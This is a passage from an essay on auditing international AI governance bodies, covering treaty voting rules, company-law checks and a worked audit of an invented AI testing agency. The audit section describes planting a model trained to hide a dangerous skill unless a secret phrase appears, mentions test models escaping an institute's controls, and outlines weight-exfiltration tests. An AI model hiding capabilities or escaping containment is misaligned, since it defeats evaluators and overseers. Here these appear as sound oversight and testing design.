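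The auditors did not prevent the fraud, but their questions led to action within weeks, whereas UNOPS took more than two years after the first complaint to suspend its deputy director. Intelsat's treaty made its management responsible to the Board of Governors, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

### Who could stop an audit

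The Forethought draft does not provide for an executive head, a risk function or an auditor. If the organisation appointed a chief risk officer anyway, the United States could decide alone whether to dismiss her or hold an audit, because neither is on the draft's list of major decisions.

| | Scher and colleagues | Forethought | Intelsat's rules from 1973, if they applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could dismiss a chief risk officer? | The Director-General, unless a Council member vetoed it | The United States | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three |
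| Who could order an audit? | The United States and China together | The United States | The same majorities |
| Who could block an audit? | The United States or China | The United States | Four governors with more than a third of the votes |

The gap in Forethought's design could weaken enforcement of the organisation's responsible scaling policy, which would be similar to the safety framework in the "CERN for AI" blueprint. The policy needs a two-thirds vote, but a simple majority could dismiss a chief risk officer who reported a contractor for breaking it. The United States could therefore dismiss the officer without its allies' votes, though it would need them to change the policy.

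Adding her dismissal to the list of major decisions would fix this, because the United States would then need about 15 more percentage points of the vote to dismiss her. Adding audits to the list would not help, because an audit would then need two-thirds of the votes and the United States could still block it with its 52%.

### The case for concentrated power

Both groups argue that a more equal arrangement would never be adopted. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and China lead AI development and that no agreement could work without them. They also want rules that can change quickly because, by one estimate they cite, better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level. They add that a consensus rule makes it hard for one government to loosen the limits under short-term pressure.

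Forethought argues that the realistic alternative to its design is American control without allies. A smaller group can agree sooner, and an American majority would keep routine decisions fast while still letting allies constrain the most important ones. Forethought concedes that its choice of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people.

Scher and colleagues also address the fear that their treaty would help authoritarian governments by concentrating computers in monitored buildings and tracking researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave it under the control of one to ten people. If they are right, their treaty is better than no treaty, but that is no reason for it to lack an auditor. Speed matters when a training limit becomes unsafe overnight, and an auditor reading last year's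 access logs would not delay the response.

Vetoes held by two rivals also protect only against cheating by one of them. The technical body could exempt from the training limit activities it considers safe, and only a Council member could object. If Washington and Beijing each wanted an exemption for a favoured laboratory, they could allow both. The other members would have no vote on the exemptions and no auditor to tell them about them.

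Forethought's design depends on a later renegotiation, as Intelsat's did. The interim terms would last until five years after the arrival of AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. America's allies in Intelsat could wait because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the American lead in AI might grow instead, which would make the United States less willing to give up influence. With 52% of the vote and half of the computers on its soil, the United States might see little need to negotiate.

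The allies' best chance to demand audit rights is before they join. The Netherlands, for example, has leverage because it is home to the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

### What the treaties could borrow from company law

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI to one or more ordinary companies under national law, with shares open to investors around the world, rather than creating a new treaty organisation. He argues that property rights may be more dependable than treaties. The United States cut Britain off from nuclear technology in 1946 despite written wartime promises, and Congress can override a treaty with a later statute. But the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners, including foreign shareholders, when it seizes their property.

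Such a company would have no immunity, so courts, regulators and police could act against it. But foreign governments would have little power beyond their shares, control over what the company sold in their own countries, and diplomacy. In Bostrom's main example, the United States would set the safety rules. Founders might also hold special shares with up to 1,000 votes each, and could then choose the board that appointed the chief risk officer.

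Company law has a useful check on dominant shareholders. In Britain, small companies can usually skip an audit, but holders of 10% of the shares can insist on one. If Forethought's treaty had the same rule, the eight smaller founders could use their combined 15% to order an audit that the United States opposed. They might misuse this right by harassing a contractor or learning its secrets, so the treaty could allow one such audit a year and let only security-cleared auditors see the technical files.

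A council of two needs a different rule, since neither member is a minority. An audit could go ahead unless both members voted against it, so neither could block one alone. If each member objected with probability 0.1, independently, 99% of audits would take place, compared with 81% if both had to approve.

The World Trade Organization adopted a similar rule for its dispute rulings in 1995, and its later history shows how a member can get around such a rule. A ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it or one of the parties appeals. But appeal judges could still be appointed only if no member objected, and the United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. A losing party could then keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing to a court that could not hear the appeal.

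An AI treaty would therefore have to protect the auditor's post and budget as well as the right to an audit. The serving auditor would stay until the members agreed on a successor, and the last audit budget would renew automatically until they agreed on a new one. A single member could then delay a change of auditor but could not leave the post vacant.

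## How to audit an international AI agency: a worked example

An auditor with a protected post and budget still has to know what to look for. This example uses an invented International AI Testing Agency, which tests the most capable AI models before developers release them. It has 40 member states, a 15-seat board and 400 staff. Developers send it about 30 models a year, and it publishes a verdict on each. The figures and audit results are also invented.

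### Who reports to whom

```
Members' assembly (40 states)
├── External auditor
├── Audit committee (5 outside experts)
│   └── Internal audit (8 staff)
└── Board (15 states)
    ├── Risk committee (4 outside experts, 3 board members)
    │   └── Chief risk officer and risk function (20 staff)
    └── Executive head
        └── Testing, security and administration (371 staff)
```

The executive head sees what the auditors and the chief risk officer write and can respond to it, but cannot stop it from reaching the governments.

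The agency's risk committee combines board members, who represent governments, with experts, one of whom is the chair. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the major economies, recommends in *Corporate governance* (2026) that a bank's risk committee have an independent chair and an independent majority, and it does not count people under undue political influence as independent. A government's delegate would be unlikely to meet that definition. An all-expert committee would meet it, but experts have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept in exchange for knowing what a model can do. The committee therefore includes both, and it advises the board, which sets the risk appetite.

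The founders gave the board, not the executive head, the power to dismiss the chief risk officer, so that she can oppose the head more freely. Dismissal takes ten of the board's 15 votes. The Basel Committee wants a bank's board or its risk committee to approve the chief risk officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget. It also wants a bank that removes its officer to announce this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The agency has no supervisor, so it sends the reasons to the external auditor, who also hears the officer's side.

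Some banks let the chief risk officer veto a loan but not approve one, because she might hesitate to criticise a loan she had approved. The agency copies this rule for hazardous tests. The head approves the tests, the chief risk officer can veto them, and the head can appeal a veto to the risk committee.

The external auditor could be one national audit office or two from rival states. INTOSAI's *Arrangements for Audit of International Institutions* (2019), guidance from the association of national audit offices, prefers a single office because communication is simpler. It allows a group for large organisations such as the UN and NATO. The group should have at most three or four members, with a lead auditor responsible for the overall opinion.

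The agency appoints one audit office, from a country without a leading AI company, for six years, the maximum term INTOSAI suggests. In a joint audit by two rival states' offices, each would have a reason to check whether the agency had favoured the other's companies. But the offices would have to agree on who leads, and two teams would learn the agency's secrets. Audit offices also differ in how independent they are at home (China's is a department of the central government). Rival states' audit offices may instead send observers with security clearance, who can publish a dissent. For states that prefer a joint audit, INTOSAI's *Cooperative Audits between SAIs* offers a model agreement.

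INTOSAI's *Audit of International Institutions* (2019) warns that some audit offices have no legal power to audit an international body, that others may not accept payment for it, and that people could sue an audit office over its work. If an auditor lost a copy of a model's weights, the developer might sue the audit office, which may not share the agency's immunity. The audit contract should specify who would pay in that case.

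### What the companies promise

Most AI companies have published plans with far fewer of these checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In December 2025 it found board-level risk committee oversight at three of the 12: OpenAI, Anthropic and the South Korean company Naver. That count is generous, because Anthropic's board received reports on its models but had no designated risk committee. Eight companies scored zero for an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

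The scores measure published promises, and a company may do more than it promises. Amazon and Meta both scored zero on internal audit because their frameworks gave internal auditors no stated part in managing AI risk, although Schuett found that the big technology companies all seemed to have internal auditors. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement, and companies revise their frameworks often.

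A company that adopted the best promise any of the 12 made on each criterion would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy committees and auditors from older industries, whereas good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. The agency's founders could likewise fill every post in the diagram in the first year and still be unable to estimate how likely a disaster is.

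The board writes its risk appetite as limits that an auditor can check, because a promise to keep risk "acceptable" is too vague to audit. For example, no copy of a developer's weights may leave the isolated network, and staff must be able to stop any test within ten minutes of an alarm.

### Standards for the auditors

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in force since January 2025, govern the agency's eight internal auditors. The standards list late documents, denied access, pressure to change a finding, and a budget too small for the work as warning signs that managers are interfering. For public bodies that cannot give their auditors the independence the standards require, the IIA recommends an audit committee of members of the public who are independent of management. The agency's five outside experts serve as this committee.

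At least every five years, an outside assessor must review the internal auditors. Two organisations that review each other do not count as independent, but a rotation among three or more may. The agency could join such a rotation with, say, the IAEA and the OPCW, whose auditors also work on secret inspections. At least one reviewer must be a certified internal auditor, but none has to understand AI, so the agency's own rules should require that at least one does.

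Five years is also a long wait for a new body, since the agency would issue about 150 verdicts before its first review. The rule is only a minimum, so the founders set the first review after two years. A good result would mean that the auditors work properly, but it would not mean that the laboratory is safe.

The external auditor needs a mandate to examine more than the accounts. INTOSAI wants it to include performance and special audits, with unrestricted access to records and staff. If the agency's own experts cannot supply enough evidence, the auditor should be able to bring in outside experts. The founders write all these standards into the agency's financial regulations because, like the European Investment Bank's banking rules, they come from elsewhere and nobody can impose them.

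### How many errors get past three checks

Suppose the testing team catches 70% of its own serious errors, the risk function catches 60% of those that reach it, and internal audit catches half of the rest. If the three work independently, the share that nobody catches is:

(1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.06

Six errors in every 100 go undetected. If the internal auditors read the risk function's file and approve it, they catch nothing new, because they have seen only the evidence that already misled the risk function. The number of undetected errors then doubles to 12 in every 100.

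| How the checks work | Calculation | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 6% |
| Internal audit repeats half of the risk function's work and accepts the rest | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.75 | 9% |
| Internal audit accepts all of it | 0.3 × 0.4 | 12% |
| Independent checks, but one error in ten leaves no trace in the records | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.06 | 15.4% |

The last row is the most worrying. If all three lines depend on logs that the testing team keeps, a better auditor helps only a little. Raising internal audit's success rate from 50% to 80% would cut the total from 15.4% to 12.2%, while halving the share of errors that leave no trace would cut it to 10.7%. The agency therefore sends a second copy of its computers' logs to a machine that only the auditors control.

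The IIA lets internal auditors rely on other people's work, which saves time and may be the only way to cover a technical subject. The auditors must document why they trust that work, and they remain responsible for the conclusion. These rules make careless reliance riskier for the auditors, but they do not replace the missing check.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real organisation. The external auditor can estimate them by planting errors, such as a wrong score or a forged permission, and counting how many each line finds. If the testing team finds 14 of 20, its true rate could still be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Planted errors also test whether the lines work independently. With 100 planted errors and the rates above, independent lines would together miss about six. They would miss 12 or more by chance less than 2% of the time, so 12 misses would be good evidence that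 someone is signing off without checking.

Staff may resent being tested with planted errors, and those errors must never reach a published verdict. The audit committee's chair keeps a sealed list of them, and the auditors remove any that staff have missed before the agency publishes.

### Stolen weights

The agency's external auditor sends eight people, including security engineers and AI researchers, to spend three months auditing the agency's four main risks. They write down what would count as a failure before they see any evidence. The first risk they examine is the theft of a developer's weights.

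The auditors start with each developer's contract, which states how many copies of its models the agency may make and when it must delete them. They compare these terms with the agency's inventory, and then with what is on the storage machines, because a forgotten backup will not be in the inventory. They interview the people who run the storage and some who have recently left, one at a time, and ask each how they would steal a model. If three people independently mention the same maintenance laptop, the auditors inspect it.

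The logs contain 2,000 sessions in which somebody opened a model's files. If 100 of them broke the rules, a random sample of 60 would include at least one about 95% of the time, but it would have only a 3% chance of including a theft carried out in a single session. So the auditors have a computer search all 2,000 sessions for unusual hours, new devices and large transfers, and they read the sampled ones to learn whether staff had a good reason to open the files.

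The auditors then test whether a model could be stolen. With the audit committee's consent, they place a file of random numbers, as large as a real model, beside the real ones, and a hired team tries to get it out. If a model takes up one terabyte and the network lets out ten megabytes a second, copying it takes about 28 hours. An agency that reviews its traffic once a week could find out days too late. The team also tries to carry a storage drive out of the building, which network alarms would not detect.

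### A false "safe" verdict

A dangerous model can pass because somebody changed its score, as World Bank managers did with country rankings, or because honest testers did not find the danger. The auditors need different evidence for each case.

To find altered scores, the auditors check that the test plan was written before the results and that every later change has a recorded reason. They also check the agency's contracts for clauses that let developers edit or delay its findings. Such a clause counts as a failure even if no developer has used it. The agency should expect developers to ask for one, because all 12 companies in the December 2025 study scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators report without interference.

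To find honest mistakes, the auditors ask each tester in private which published verdict they trust least, and why. They select every verdict that came close to the pass mark, plus ten others at random, and have outside specialists retest those models. The specialists look especially at how much effort went into the original tests. An attacker may spend weeks adjusting a model or connecting it to other software, so a tester who typed in only 100 questions has proved little. The auditors also check how old each verdict is, since new tools can make an old model more dangerous. For this reason, Microsoft promises in its framework to run a new evaluation at least every six months, according to Stelling and colleagues.

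For the live test, outside researchers train a model to hide a dangerous skill unless the question contains a secret phrase. A cooperating developer submits the model to the agency as an ordinary product. Nobody tells the testers about the hidden skill, because they would try harder if they knew.

If the agency misses the hidden skill, the board learns that the agency's tests can fail. Success is harder to interpret. An agency that misses 30% of hidden skills would still pass three trials in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten, the auditors would need 29 successes in a row, nearly as many models as the agency tests in a year. The planted skill may also be easier to find than one that a model developed by itself. The auditors can report that the agency passed, but they should publish the number of trials beside the result.

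### A test that harms outsiders

The British AI Security Institute's models escaped partly because the institute relied on an outdated judgement of the risk. The auditors therefore compare the date of each risk assessment with the date the agency received its newest model. If the assessment is older, they ask who decided that it still applied.

The most useful interviews are with the people on duty at night. The auditors ask them who may stop a test, whether they have ever stopped one, and what their manager said afterwards. An operator who thinks she needs permission to stop a test will probably wait for it, even if the manual doesn't require it.

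The auditors sample every test that had any outside connection and 25 that supposedly had none. They compare the settings on the machines with the plan that the executive head approved and the chief risk officer did not veto. Written plans often describe the first run of an experiment, while engineers change the settings for later runs.

Next, the auditors put a harmless program on a test machine and have it try to contact a computer they own. They do this ten times over two months, at random hours, including a Sunday night. Each time, they record how long an alarm takes to sound and how long staff then take to stop the machine. The two times need separate limits, because an agency can be slow to notice a problem and quick to stop it, as the British institute was.

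The auditors could cause an accident themselves, so the chief risk officer can veto this test too. She learns the method but not the dates, and her staff must not know about it.

Banks also imagine a disaster and work backwards to its causes, which the Basel Committee calls reverse stress testing. The auditors do the same by giving the agency's managers an imaginary news report in which one of its test models has shut down a hospital's computers, and asking them what must have gone wrong. If the managers name a failure that no control covers, the auditors add it to their findings.

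### Interference by a member state

Interference is the hardest of the four risks to audit, because a minister's phone call leaves little trace and the governments on the board may not want anyone to look for it.

The auditors build a calendar of every verdict, late contribution, senior appointment and contact that staff have logged with a government. They compare the contact log with the visitors' book and the head's travel expenses, and any meeting that appears in only two of the three needs an explanation. They also check whether the budget for internal audit or the risk function fell after a critical report.

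Next, the auditors list every score that changed between the draft and the final verdict. Among models from the largest contributor's companies, they find 16 changes, of which 12 helped the model. If changes were as likely to help as to hurt, 12 or more out of 16 would help only about 4% of the time. But this could happen without favouritism, because developers complain about bad scores and not good ones, so the auditors check the same figure for other countries' models. If a similar share of those changes helped, the agency has a problem with developers' appeals in general, not with one government.

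The interviews matter most. The auditors speak to every tester who worked on a disputed verdict, away from the office and without a manager present. They also speak to companies from countries with no seat on the board, because those companies will know whether they had to wait longer or answer more questions than others.

A live test can cover only part of the risk that member governments will pressure the agency. With the audit committee's consent, a caller posing as an official from a member government asks a junior employee for an unpublished result, and the auditors check whether she refuses and whether she logs the call. They cannot simulate a finance minister reminding the executive head over dinner that next year's contribution is not yet settled. Their report has to state this limit, and it should not give this control the same rating as the others based on the call alone.

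### Reporting in public on secret work

Much of what the auditors find would help a thief or embarrass a developer that did nothing wrong. INTOSAI still wants every external audit report to be public, and allows exceptions only for classified and confidential information, under clear criteria. The auditors therefore write a full report for readers with security clearance and a shorter one for the public.

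When American government auditors leave confidential or sensitive information out of a report, they should disclose the omission and explain the reason for it, according to *Reporting Confidential or Sensitive Information* from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). They should also consider whether the omission could distort the results or hide wrongdoing, and reword the report if so. GAO's *Report Content* adds that a report should include the views of the officials responsible.

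One finding in the full report names the maintenance laptop, the port it used and the storage machine it could reach. The public version might read: "One device could reach a store of model weights in breach of the agency's rules. Staff removed it on 3 March. We found no sign that anyone had copied a model. We have left out the device's location and type." Outsiders can learn from this what failed, whether it did harm and when the agency fixed it, with almost no detail that would help a thief. The public report also gives the total number of findings and how many the auditors rated serious, so readers can see how much it leaves out.

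The agency's security staff can ask the auditor to cut a passage from the public report, but the auditor decides and publishes the number of requests. If the staff still think the passage is dangerous, two security-cleared experts from the audit committee rule within ten days. The public report can omit an unrepaired fault for up to 90 days. After that, the auditor states in the public report that a serious fault remains unrepaired, without describing it. The auditor also publishes a digital fingerprint of the full report, so that anyone who reads the report after the agency declassifies it can check that nobody has rewritten it.

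A government could use security clearance to interfere with an audit, because national security services vet their own citizens and could find a problem with any auditor who had criticised the government. The agency therefore clears a pool of 30 auditors from at least ten countries before it chooses a team. A member state may object to an auditor only in writing, with reasons, before the agency chooses the team. The two experts who rule on cuts hear the objection, and the public report gives the number of objections from each state.

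The audit continues after the report is published. The IIA requires internal auditors to confirm that managers have made the repairs they promised, and to ask for an explanation if a deadline passes. For the laptop, the hired team comes back six months later, without notice, and tries again to steal the file of random numbers, because a signed form from the head of security would not be enough to confirm the repair.
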